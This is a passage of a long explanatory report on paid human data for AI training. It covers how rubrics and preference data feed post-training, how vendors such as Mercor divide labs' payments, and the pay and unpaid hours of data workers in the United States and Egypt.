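# Paying people for AI training data: expert knowledge, annotation and personal stories, and who bears the costs

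## What do AI companies buy when they pay people for new data?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from existing text, including web pages, books and computer code. The companies that train them also pay people to produce new data. For example, a lawyer writes a marking scheme for answers about contracts. A former tutor listens to short clips of speech, slowed to a tenth of their speed, and marks to the millisecond when each person starts and stops talking. An aspiring screenwriter records himself asking a pretend chatbot for a fitness plan while pots and pans clang in the kitchen. The tutor and the screenwriter appear in Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), an investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine based on interviews with more than thirty such workers.

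People like these are contributors, a word that also covers anyone whose speech or records become training data without pay. The buyers are labs, the companies that train large AI models. Between the two there is usually a data vendor, a company such as Mercor, Surge AI or Scale AI that recruits contributors and sells their output. What the lawyer sells is expert judgement, which takes professional training to produce. The tutor sells annotation: labelling, rating or correcting material so that a model can learn from it. The screenwriter sells something close to a personal record, meaning a recording, conversation, image, interview or written account drawn from someone's own life. (Only close, because he was acting. The voice and the kitchen were real.)

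Labs disclose little about their mix of training data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview lists public web data, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. It adds that workers from data platforms help with "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", but gives no quantities.

### From web text to a chatbot

A language model is first trained to predict text. Engineers give it a passage, it predicts the next word or word fragment, and they adjust its internal numbers to make the correct prediction more likely. After enough training, the model can continue almost any document, but it is not yet a good assistant. It may follow a question with four more questions, because many web pages are lists of questions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*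 that predicting the next word of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions. Engineers teach the model how to respond and carry out tasks in a later stage called post-training, which uses much of the data that labs pay for.

Ouyang and his co-workers at OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They began with an existing model, GPT-3, and about forty contractors. People wrote example answers to some 13,000 prompts (the requests a user might type), and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers.

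The contractors next made preference comparisons, ranking several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. In the usual formula, the predicted chance that a person would prefer one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores. If one answer scores a point higher, that chance is 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made.

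In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model wrote answers to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and the training procedure made high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. No contractor had to read these answers, because the reward model had already been trained on the judgements of a few dozen people. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the result reflected the preferences of that particular group.

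Human raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. By this measure, a modest amount of human work improved usefulness more than a hundredfold increase in size did. Raters who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, which suggests that the raters who had produced it weren't simply favoring what they had taught the model.

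### How a rubric becomes a reward

A preference comparison records which answer someone preferred, but not why. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Rubrics as Rewards* that reward models built on such comparisons tend to rely on superficial features such as length and formatting. Labs can avoid this problem in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the final number or run the code. A computer can't check a legal memo this way, so labs pay professionals to write a rubric, which is a checklist of criteria, with points, that a person or machine can use to grade an answer.

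Suppose the question is whether a shop may end a supply contract because one delivery came nine days late. The contract allows termination for a "material breach", after written notice and thirty days in which the supplier can put things right. A lawyer might write this rubric:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Explains that the shop must first give written notice and wait thirty days | 4 |
| Explains why one late delivery may not be a material breach | 3 |
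| Mentions that the shop may be able to claim damages without ending the contract | 2 |
| Cites the clauses on which the advice relies | 1 |

An answer that meets the first and third items earns 4 + 2 = 6 points out of 10, a reward of 0.6. The model can't learn from that score alone, so it has to write several answers to the same question for comparison. If it writes four that score 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the average is 0.4. A widely used method called group relative policy optimization then shifts the model towards the answer that beat the average and away from the two that fell below it. In practice the groups are bigger (Gunjal and colleagues used sixteen answers per prompt) and the process runs over thousands of prompts.

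Adding up points is a common way to score an answer, according to *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a statistical alternative. The same answer can score differently under other methods. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues at Surge AI, 2026) rewards the share of criteria met, so our answer, which meets two of four, would get 0.5. It would fail under a rule that every criterion is essential. The rubrics for law and finance in *PRBench* (2025) also include negative points for faults. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by giving a language model the whole rubric and asking for one overall mark, and they found fixed weights brittle. If that holds up elsewhere, the lawyer's list of what matters is worth more than the exact points assigned to each item.

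The marker is usually another language model, which *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of professional work, describes as common practice for open-ended tasks. It works best when each criterion is a short statement that is either true or false of the answer. In *APEX-Agents*, Mercor's researchers Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) checked their automated marker against 747 human verdicts on such criteria, and it matched 98.5% of them. Much of a rubric's commercial appeal is that a professional writes it once and a machine can apply it to as many answers as the lab generates.

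Training on expert rubrics improved models' scores in two experiments. Mehta and colleagues trained an openly available model on 1,000 customer-support tasks at a fictional seller of computer parts. After one pass through the tasks, the model met every criterion on 37% of unseen tasks, up from 25%, and it also improved on three outside tests. Surge sells such training material, so it has an interest in the result. A smaller experiment in *Autorubric* (2026) had more modest results. Training against expert-curated criteria raised the average score from 0.756 to 0.795, with the largest gains in style, phrasing and format, but the model still failed some criteria about content and facts.

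### What the experts hand over

Vendors now order rubrics and several other products from professionals, often from the same person in the same week. Dzieza found that some contributors wrote rubrics and others graded them. Others wrote "golden outputs", the trade's term for ideal responses to a prompt, such as the memo that a good lawyer would send the shop. A lab can train a model to imitate a golden output or use it as a reference when marking. Some contributors also had to explain every step that led them to the golden output, in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself. This explanation, called a "reasoning trace", shows the model how to approach similar tasks.

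Labs also ask for "stumpers", prompts that the current model fails, because questions it always gets right are useless for this kind of training. In the contract example, if all four answers had scored 0.6, none would have beaten the average and the model would have learned nothing. Questions it always gets wrong are useless for the same reason. Barber and Denain, who interviewed eighteen people in this business for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI in early 2026, report that buyers want the model to succeed at least 2% or 3% of the time. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the success rate reaches about 70%. Labs therefore need new stumpers as their models improve.

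The most elaborate product is the simulated workplace. It is a type of reinforcement learning environment, which combines a setting where a model can take actions, such as searching files or editing a spreadsheet, with tasks and a way to grade them. Mercor has published one set of simulated workplaces as a test for AI agents, described by Vidgen and colleagues. Teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers took roles such as partner and associate, with one expert playing the customer, and spent five to ten days delivering an invented project. They emailed each other, did research, and made spreadsheets and slide decks. This produced 33 "worlds" with an average of 166 files each. Experts then wrote 480 tasks that a model could complete only by working through those files, with a rubric and a reference answer for each task. The project involved 256 people.

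AI companies pay consultants to invent a consultancy because the web mostly holds finished documents, such as consultants' reports. It rarely includes the emails that led to a report, the spreadsheet with the error in it, or the reason a partner sent the first draft back. Companies that have this material keep it private. TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share* describes expert contractors as a way around this. It also reports that Mercor advertised for a startup founder or chief technology officer who could "authorize access" to a working codebase, which comes close to buying a company's data outright. Few people would write a rubric for a single question unless they were paid. For the legal test *LexRubric* (2026), three different legal experts worked in turn on each item.

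It is less clear how much of this people must write themselves. Gunjal and colleagues compared medical rubrics written by people with rubrics written by a language model. Models trained with the human-written rubrics scored 34.8% on a test of health advice. Those trained with machine-written rubrics scored 35.9% when the rubric-writing model could see a reference answer, and 32.0% when it could not. These results suggest that a model can draft the rubric if it has a good answer to work from, so the scarce thing experts contribute may be that answer.

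### Annotation and personal records

Annotation requires less expertise and covers more kinds of task. The contributor may draw a box around a pedestrian in a photograph, transcribe a recording, choose the better of two chatbot answers, or try to provoke a model into saying something harmful (adversarial testing, or "red teaming"). The lab receives a label, score or correction for a particular item. The web has vast amounts of photographs, recordings and text, but it lacks consistent labels for them and cannot contain people's judgments of answers that a new model has just produced.

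Annotation can overlap with expert judgement. Journalists who rate chatbot text are doing annotation, but they use the editorial skill of judging whether writing is clear and accurate, as the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* observes.

The value of personal records comes from the person or setting they capture. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (Tubaro, 2025) describes how some workers record their voices for pay, while others transcribe the recordings and note the speaker's mood or the background noise. Plenty of speech is already online, but much of it was performed for an audience. A voice assistant has to handle interruptions, half-sentences and clattering pans, and ordinary people seldom publish recordings that contain them.

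Labs can also obtain such records without buying them. Most of the prompts used to train InstructGPT came from customers who typed them into a trial page, where OpenAI warned them in a recurring notice that it might train on their prompts. Labs can then pay other people to annotate these records. For one project, a contributor in Dzieza's account rated what seemed to be real conversations with chatbots, many apparently from people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English.

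### From image labels to professional work

The trade began with image labels. In the late 2000s, researchers building ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled photographs, paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online tasks, to confirm what each image showed. Vendors such as Scale AI later hired contractors in poorer countries for similarly simple labelling. Chat models needed people who could write. *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI model that answered questions by searching the web, used ten contractors from the freelancing site Upwork and 46 from Surge AI. Most had a university degree, and the five busiest produced about half the data. According to *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022), the InstructGPT labellers came through Upwork and Scale AI.

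AI labs turned to professionals around 2024. That year OpenAI released o1, a model that had learned by trial and error on math and code problems with checkable answers, and labs looked for other work they could grade. Mercor, which started in 2023 by matching overseas engineers with technology companies, received so many requests from AI developers for skilled people that it changed its business. By early 2026, Dzieza had found advertisements for chefs, police sergeants and wildlife-conservation scientists, and older vendors had begun to sell training environments as well as labels. In October 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* described platforms placing doctors, lawyers and engineers with labs to teach and grade models. Simple work has continued too, sometimes at the same company. In late 2025, about 5,000 people on one Mercor project for Meta were tagging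 whatever appeared in Instagram videos.

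## Who buys and sells this data, who keeps the money, and will demand last?

Mercor was the only vendor between Meta and the people tagging Instagram videos. Sometimes there is also a recruiting brand or a subcontractor between the vendor and the contributor, and each intermediary takes a cut.

### From the lab's order to the contributor

Suppose a lab wants its model to give better advice on supply contracts. A data vendor bases its quote on lawyers' usual pay for similar work and the hours the job will take, according to 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an investigation by a Chinese technology outlet. It then adds the cost of organising the workflow, writing rubrics, building any simulated workplace and catching mistakes. The lab pays an agreed sum per task or per project, and the vendor pays the lawyers out of it. Contracts typically last at least a quarter, according to Kourabi and Patel's *RL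 Environments and RL for Science* (2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. OpenAI processes contractors' data through its own private platform, Feather.

One founder told Barber and Denain that the big vendors' main attraction is that "they have the guys" and can staff a project faster than a lab could hire. Another said that experts are fairly easy to find and that managing them and checking their work is the hard part. That would explain why, in February 2026, recruiters from Mercor began messaging the employees who run projects at micro1, a smaller vendor. Forbes' *The AI Talent Wars Have Hit Data Labeling* (2026) quotes the promise of an "extremely aggressive offer", with cash signing bonuses.

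Surge AI shows how few employees a vendor needs. According to the encyclopedia entry *Surge AI*, it had 110 employees in 2025 and revenue of $1.2 billion in 2024. That is about $11 million per employee. Contributors do most of the work, joining through subsidiaries such as Data Annotation and Task Up. Surge's clients include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic. Its founder, Edwin Chen, says the company made a profit almost from its first day. *Feeding the machine*, a feature on the industry, cites a Forbes estimate that he still owns about 75% of it.

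Scale AI was the best-known vendor until its clients began to doubt its independence, after Meta invested about $14 billion in it in June 2025. A vendor can see from a lab's orders what the lab is trying to teach its next model, and Meta's rivals didn't want Meta to find out. Kourabi and Patel report that several labs mostly stopped buying from Scale. *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* recounts that Reuters had already learned that Google planned to leave. *Feeding the machine* gives Scale's 2024 revenue as $870 million, while Kourabi and Patel put it above $1.4 billion, so the company's size before the deal is uncertain.

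Two other vendors began in staffing and recruitment. Turing started by supplying technical workers and now also sells replicas of websites for training models. Handshake ran a job-search network for students and graduates before it began placing them in AI training work. Unusually, it employs about 800 experts full-time, according to the Chinese finance outlet Z Finance (2026), in *大模型数据的隐秘江湖*.

Subcontracting can leave very little at the end of the chain. Z Finance describes a Chinese order worth 5 million yuan (about $740,000) that passed through successive layers of subcontractors until the price was 1.5 to 3 yuan (22 to 44 US cents) per item. This is one order and may be extreme, but it is a reason to be careful with any figure for what "contributors" receive, because a vendor's payment to a subcontractor may be mistaken for pay to the people doing the work.

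### How Mercor divides a lab's payment

Mercor's financial figures are the most detailed to have come out. In July 2026, Cory Weinberg and Julia Hornstein of The Information reported on financial documents from the company, which was then raising money. Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of the year, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Mercor told potential investors that its top customers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and newer labs such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab.

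The cost figures come from a Chinese summary of the same report, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). Mercor pays roughly two thirds of its revenue to contractors. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of delivering the work, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. The company forecast 46% for 2027 and 56% for 2030. *揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026) gives the same two thirds and 33%, but it also relies on The Information, so it doesn't independently confirm these figures.

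Of every $100 that a lab pays Mercor, about $67 goes to contributors and $33 stays with the company. Over the half-year, that is about $410 million for contributors and $205 million for Mercor. Mercor's share isn't profit, because the company still has to pay for staff, rent and large computing bills. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, says it spends three times as much on running AI models as on salaries.

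Gross revenue counts the whole $100, including the $67 that Mercor passes on. Net revenue, as the term is often used for marketplaces and staffing agencies, counts only the $33 that Mercor keeps. A vendor that reports gross revenue therefore looks three times as big as one that does the same business and reports net. The choice also changes how expensive the company looks. The research firm Sacra estimates that Mercor's gross revenue had reached an annual rate of $3 billion by the end of October 2026. Investors valued Mercor at $20 billion the following month, which is less than seven times gross revenue but about twenty times net, if the split hasn't changed.

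(An annual rate is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. For a company growing this quickly it runs far ahead of the books. Sacra has Mercor finishing 2025 at a rate of $760 million, yet The Information's figures imply that it took in only about $360 million that year.)

The table below shows the same $100 at each reported and forecast margin. The last column is an upper limit on contributors' pay, since direct costs can include other things.

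| Period | Mercor keeps | Left for contributors and other direct costs |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $27 | $73 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $33 | $67 |
| 2027 (forecast) | $46 | $54 |
| 2030 (forecast) | $56 | $44 |

The table could reflect a plan to cut contributors' pay by a third, but their share can also fall while their pay stays the same. If Mercor keeps paying $67 for a piece of work and wants a 56% margin, it has to charge about $152 for that work instead of $100.

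A vendor can keep more of the money by selling the same data several times. Two founders told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. If a dataset would sell for $100 to one exclusive buyer or $25 to each of several, six non-exclusive buyers would bring in $150. The lawyer who earned $67 for writing it would still get $67, so the vendor's share would rise from 33% to 55%. Chirag Mahapatra, a vice-president of Mercor, told 硅星人 that some datasets go to several buyers, which spreads the cost of the experts' time across orders. Software could also raise the margin. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, which builds simulated workplaces.

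This doesn't make the forecast good news for contributors. In the resale example, the vendor gets all the extra money because the lawyer sold her time and kept no claim on later sales. These figures also cover only one company, and Surge and Scale may divide a lab's payment quite differently.

Judging by the accounts, Mercor's best-known statistic is better understood as the size of its recruiting pool. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, writes of "more than five million experts in our network getting paid" to train AI models. If Mercor had spread $410 million evenly over five million people, each would have received $82 for the half-year. Even at October's faster rate, with the same split, the average would be about $400 a year. Most of the five million must earn very little from Mercor, or nothing.

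### What labs spend

Estimates of the labs' total spending come from leaks, analysts and vendors, and they don't measure the same thing. ARI's *AI Data Annotation Risks* (2025), a white paper from an American policy group, cites Time magazine as reporting that each leading lab spends roughly $1 billion a year on annotation. Barber and Denain mention a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion over the following year on reinforcement learning environments alone. OpenAI's internal forecasts, as described in PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*, put the cost of acquiring training data much lower, at $500 million for one year. Kourabi and Patel believe OpenAI spends more on data than Anthropic does, which is hard to reconcile with that forecast unless it leaves out much of what they count.

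Vendors' revenue offers a rough check. Surge and Scale together took in at least $2 billion in 2024, though not all of it came from labs. If model makers still accounted for 91% of Mercor's revenue in October 2026, they were paying it at an annual rate of about $2.7 billion. Several billion dollars a year therefore looks like a safe estimate for the whole market, though a more exact figure would be a guess.

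Forbes reported that China's six largest AI labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. Two entrepreneurs gave Forbes the figure and said they got it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). It covers labelling of every kind. Z Finance puts China's whole core budget for advanced data at no more than 2 billion yuan, or about $295 million. Both figures can be right only if much of the $500 million goes on simpler work.

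The figures for single items are firmer. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees put the price of a training task at $200 to $2,000, and contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter. 硅星人 reports similar prices in China: 1,000 to 3,000 yuan ($150 to $440) for a record of a real user's actions, and around 10,000 yuan ($1,500) for a complete piece of office work with every step included. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them.

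All of this is small next to the bill for computing. Sacra reports that Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, including the cost of serving customers. But *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* argues that the human data for post-training costs more than the computing. The disagreement is partly about what to count. Barber and Denain compare spending on environments with all of OpenAI's research computing, which they put at around $19 billion for 2026 and which covers far more than training one model.

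Computing costs matter for the future of the trade because a lab loses more by training on bad tasks than it saves by buying cheap ones. Mechanize, which builds training environments, estimates that a lab spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during training, so a lab that saved $500 by buying a worse task could waste several times that amount.

### Can labs do without the people?

Labs have been replacing contributors' work with computing for years, and preference comparisons were an early target. With AI feedback, a model reads two answers and picks the one that better follows a list of written principles. The lab then trains a reward model on those picks. Anthropic published a well-known version, Constitutional AI, in 2022. Once the principles are written, more comparisons require only computing. But a model that can't spot a false statement about contract law can reward an answer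 that contains one, so someone who can spot it still has to check the model's picks.

Automatic graders similarly replace some expert work, since the lab no longer has to pay a lawyer to mark each answer. Models can sometimes draft the rubrics too, and some companies now build tools for this. Kourabi and Patel see "significant upside" in this approach, but say that people still write most rubrics and that labs are focusing on human data for now.

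Labs can already produce programming tasks with hardly any paid experts. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a public project that began with about 450,000 proposed code changes from the code-sharing site GitHub. Software discarded those that were incomplete or badly described. A language model worked out how to install each program, and the software then ran the program's tests before and after the change. A change became a training task only if at least one test failed before it and every failed test passed afterwards. That left 21,336 tasks, fewer than one in twenty of the original changes, and nobody was paid to write them. The Chinese lab DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub to train one of its models. The programmers who wrote the original code also contributed to these tasks, but were not paid for that contribution.

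Few professions have anything like GitHub, so to train a model in law, medicine or finance, a lab needs a simulated workplace, and people have to create its contents. 茄子 notes that some researchers expect such environments to replace human feedback in certain areas. They may be right once an environment is running, since the model practises and software scores the results. But professionals still have to design the tasks, write the expected solutions and decide what counts as success.

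A lab may not need to pay for the same thing twice. It can reuse a replica website for later models. According to 硅星人, a lab that buys 100,000 items may rework them into 300,000 and won't buy the same material again, so a vendor that has supplied one branch of law has to move on to another. The market can therefore keep growing while demand for any particular person's knowledge runs out.

In Mercor's funding announcement, Foody writes that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models grow more capable. The announcement offers little evidence for this, though the year's figures are consistent with it. Mercor had forecast an annual revenue rate of $2.8 billion for the end of 2026, and Sacra estimates that it had passed that by October. Its rival AfterQuery was valued at $300 million in April and a reported $3.2 billion in September, according to the Chinese tech podcast 硅谷101. A valuation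 measures what investors expect, so it is weaker evidence of demand than revenue. Mercor, which hopes to sell the labs more data, also told 硅星人 that they have so far obtained only 2% to 5% of the data they need.

Even if spending does compound, the money could go to fewer people with rarer skills. Mahapatra says that being very good at Python is no longer enough for an engineer to work for Mercor, which now wants to see the engineer connect a customer-management system to other tools. As models learn to do the ordinary parts of a profession, the tasks they still fail require more unusual experience, and many people who qualified last year won't qualify next year.

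Labs also have good reasons to avoid paying vendors. OpenAI is building its own human data team, and xAI took a similar approach from the start. 硅星人 reports that about nine in ten researchers at DeepSeek work on data, and at similar labs a team may label data while it waits for its turn on the chips. Anthropic instead is often the first customer of new environment companies, and Kourabi and Patel think it wants many suppliers to compete so that prices fall. More than 35 such companies had appeared by January 2026, most with fewer than twenty employees. If a lab hires contributors directly, the vendor loses its share but the contributors may keep their work and even gain from the change, whereas they lose out if the work is automated.

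With buyers like these, a 56% margin looks optimistic unless Mercor finds other customers, which it plans to do. It expects start-ups and large companies outside AI to bring in more revenue than the model makers by 2028, and the model makers' share of revenue to fall below a third by 2030. Its fundraising documents already list the bank Citi and two other financial firms as clients.

China is another potential source of customers, but a politically risky one. Mercor intends to open an office in Asia next year, partly to win business from Chinese model developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, published on the legal site Lawfare, Dagher (2026) calls on Washington to use existing law to stop such sales. Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that the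 founders of micro1 and Scale have attacked Mercor for selling to Chinese clients. Foody denies that Mercor is helping anyone copy American models. The critics compete with Mercor, but a government ban would end its Chinese orders regardless of their motives.

### Who loses if orders stop

Labs have cut their spending on data from time to time, as Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information observed after Scale missed its revenue and profit targets for a year. Meta suspended its work with Mercor in 2026 after a data breach. Chinese labs have started to compare models trained with and without a given vendor's data, and they may permanently blacklist a vendor whose data makes no difference. Mercor gets 91% of its revenue from model makers, so a decision by any one of its largest clients could hurt it, a risk that Hornstein pointed out in The Information.

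The lab risks least. It keeps the data it has bought, and it can order more when it likes.

The vendor's position is better than that 91% suggests, because its largest cost, paying contributors, falls when it has less work to sell. If the lab in the $100 example halves its order, and Mercor pays contributors only for work it can sell, their income falls by $33.50 and Mercor's share by $16.50, so contributors bear two thirds of the loss. Mercor still has to cover its salaries and computing from a smaller sum, and a long slump could put it out of business, but it has financial protection that contributors lack. It raised $750 million in November 2026, in a deal that also let employees sell some of their shares. A lawyer paid by the task has no shares to sell, and her work may not return when orders recover if the lab no longer needs her branch of law.

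Handshake, by contrast, has to pay its 800 full-time experts their salaries even in months when labs order no work, so it bears the cost of slow periods, at least until it lays people off.

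## What are contributors paid, and why do rates differ so much?

Most contributors are paid by the hour or by the task, unlike Handshake's 800 experts, who receive a salary. In late 2026, advertised hourly rates ranged from about $12 to $400. These rates cover only recorded work, and the advertisements don't show how many paid hours a person will get or how many unpaid hours come with them, so estimating earnings requires separate evidence.

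### What the advertisements offer

PYMNTS, citing a Bloomberg report in October 2026, listed hourly rates of $400 for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed-matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. Bethan Staton of the Financial Times found that Mercor paid some radiologists as much as $375. These are top rates for particular openings, and they make the news because they are unusual.

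*The AI Training Rate Card* gives a broader picture. It comes from AITraining.jobs, a job board that reads the platforms' public listings every hour. On December 4, 2026, the board counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate. It also calculates each platform's median rate in a given field, which is the middle rate when the listings are sorted by pay. The table shows the platforms with the highest and lowest medians in four professions.

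| Field | Highest median advertised | Lowest median advertised |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |

Even on the platform with the highest median for law, then, a typical listing offers about a third of the $400 in the headlines.

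For roles open to US residents, the median rate was $90 an hour for mathematics and science, and the same for red teaming. The platform made a large difference here too, with a red-teaming median of $150 at AfterQuery and $50 at Mercor. Language is a poor guide to pay, at least for English, where platform medians ranged from $12 at OpenTrain AI to $160 at Alignerr.

In law, medicine and finance combined, Surge AI's median rate was 25 times Welo Data's ($300 against $12), partly because they hire in different countries. Among roles open to US residents, the lowest median in those fields was $24, at Volga Partners, so the highest was still 12.5 times the lowest. In the typical kind of work, the best-paying platform advertised 4.35 times as much to US residents as the worst-paying one.

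Some of the remaining variation in rates must come from differences between the jobs, since a single category can include both surgeons and bookkeepers. Each listing also counts equally in the medians, whether it seeks one surgeon or 500 bookkeepers. But a lawyer who signs up with the first platform she finds could still earn much less than she would on another.

### From an hourly rate to an income

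Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million every day, according to *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times article that the Malaysian newspaper The Star carried in August. That averages about $133 per person per day, or $930 a week.

Few contractors' weeks match the average of $133 a day. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) gives Mercor's average rate in October as $110 an hour, so $133 pays for 73 minutes of work. Mercor would pay out the same total if all 30,000 people worked 73 minutes every day, including weekends, or if 6,400 worked forty-hour weeks and the other 23,600 had no work. The actual distribution is presumably somewhere in between, and it changes from week to week as projects open and close. The average also combines very different rates. EconoTimes describes a radiologist who earned about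 as much in one hour of data work as another contractor, with years of experience, earned in a week.

Earlier figures were lower. When investors valued Mercor at $10 billion, it was paying over 30,000 contractors $1.5 million a day, or about $50 each, according to Briefly's *Mercor pays over $1.5 million a day to humans training AI*. Staton's profile put the payout at about $2 million, or $67 each. All these accounts use the same round number of contractors, so pay per person may have grown less than the averages suggest. If the number of contractors has grown along with the payouts, today's average is below $133.

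Some contributors are paid very well. In Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?*, one Mercor contractor says they will never again make as much money as they are making now.

To compare such work with an ordinary job, we need the effective hourly pay, which is total pay divided by all the hours a person gives, including waiting, unpaid training and unrecorded work. Suppose a contributor is paid for 20 hours in a week at $45 an hour, or $900. She also spends 6 hours at her computer waiting for tasks and 4 hours on work that the platform's timer doesn't record. Her effective pay for those 30 hours is $30 an hour, a third less than the advertised rate. Effective pay can be much lower on short projects. If she spends 4 unpaid hours on qualification tests and then gets only 2 hours of work, she earns $90 for 6 hours, or $15 an hour.

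### What American data workers reported

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* provides the best American evidence on these unpaid hours. The Alphabet Workers Union (2025), part of the Communications Workers of America, carried out the study with TechEquity, an advocacy group, and announced it in September 2025. They surveyed 160 data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. They tested the questionnaire on union members, then shared it on social media and through worker networks. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize. Their jobs included rating search results, checking chatbot answers and moderating content.

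The median wage was $15 an hour and the median week had 29 paid hours. Together these make $22,620 a year, provided the work lasts all 52 weeks. Pay varied with employment status:

| Status | Share of respondents | Median hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| Part-time employee | 45% | $14.60 |
| Full-time employee | 36% | $21.00 |
| Independent contractor | 19% | $20.50 |

The contractors' rate is almost as high as the full-time employees', but 56% of the contractors got no pay for training time, compared with 10% of the full-time employees. Contractors also have no legal right to a minimum wage or overtime.

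Across the whole group, about two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% received any pay for time when there were no tasks, and 53% said they were not paid for taking qualification tests. For someone with the median wage and the median paid hours, three unpaid hours of waiting a week would lower effective pay from $15 an hour to $13.59, and eight would lower it to $11.76. Only 22 respondents had ever worked out their own effective pay, and 73% of them believed it had been below the minimum wage for some period.

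In the interviews, workers described how some of their work goes unrecorded. A Telus rater said he had to check a long video in a task estimated at five minutes, and that if he took ten, he was paid for five. At $14 an hour, a rate Telus raters mentioned to the researchers, that comes to $7 per hour actually worked. A former Outlier contributor had two hours to provoke a model into misbehaving and would have earned nothing if the timer ran out first.

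More than half of the respondents had at least one other job, and a quarter relied on public assistance, mainly food aid and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes.

These results come from 160 people who chose to answer, and they can't be generalised to all American data workers. The questionnaire spread through union and worker networks, so it will have reached many people with a grievance. CWA was also organising raters at GlobalLogic, one of the most common employers in the sample, and the study ends with a call for collective bargaining. The wage figure is based on 137 answers, and the figure for contractors on only 21. The study also contains slips, such as giving the share of independent contractors as 19% in one place and 23% in another. The accounts of unpaid waiting are specific and come from workers at several companies, so I doubt the practice is rare,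 but its exact extent is uncertain. The study has little bearing on lawyers and physicians, because the vendors that dominate the sample mostly hire raters.

### What Egyptian data workers reported

Pay is far lower in Egypt. *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025) reports 639 complete survey responses from people on two task platforms, Microworkers and Clickworker. The study came out in January 2026, but the responses date from May to September 2024. The researchers recruited people by posting the survey as a task on the platforms, so they didn't depend on activist networks, but they missed anyone who had stopped using the platforms. Some of the work was only loosely related to AI, such as liking videos for money.

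Respondents earned an average of $1.22 an hour, slightly more than the Egyptian average, which the researchers put at $1.01. But they spent only 12.3 hours a week on the platforms and earned an average of $58.76 a month, well below Egypt's minimum wage of about $147. Someone who could find forty hours of work a week at $1.22 would earn about $211 a month, well above the minimum wage. The shortage of tasks therefore hurts these workers at least as much as the rate does.

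Most of them earn less than the $58.76 average. Nearly half had earned less than $30 in the previous month, while about 4% had earned more than $300, which raised the average. Income was also erratic. The researchers grouped people by how much their earnings had varied over three months, and the most volatile group was the largest. That group would include someone who earned everything in one month and nothing in the other two.

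Collecting their pay also takes workers time and money. One worker said Clickworker held his pay for 39 days before sending it to PayPal, and he then had to wait until the start of the next month to transfer it to his card. In the survey, 120 people said they used unofficial intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates to bring their earnings into Egypt.

Raymond and colleagues compare the $1.22 with an average of $4.43 that the International Labour Organization reported in 2018. That survey covered 75 countries, so the difference can't show that pay in Egypt has fallen.

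### Scarce credentials and local wages

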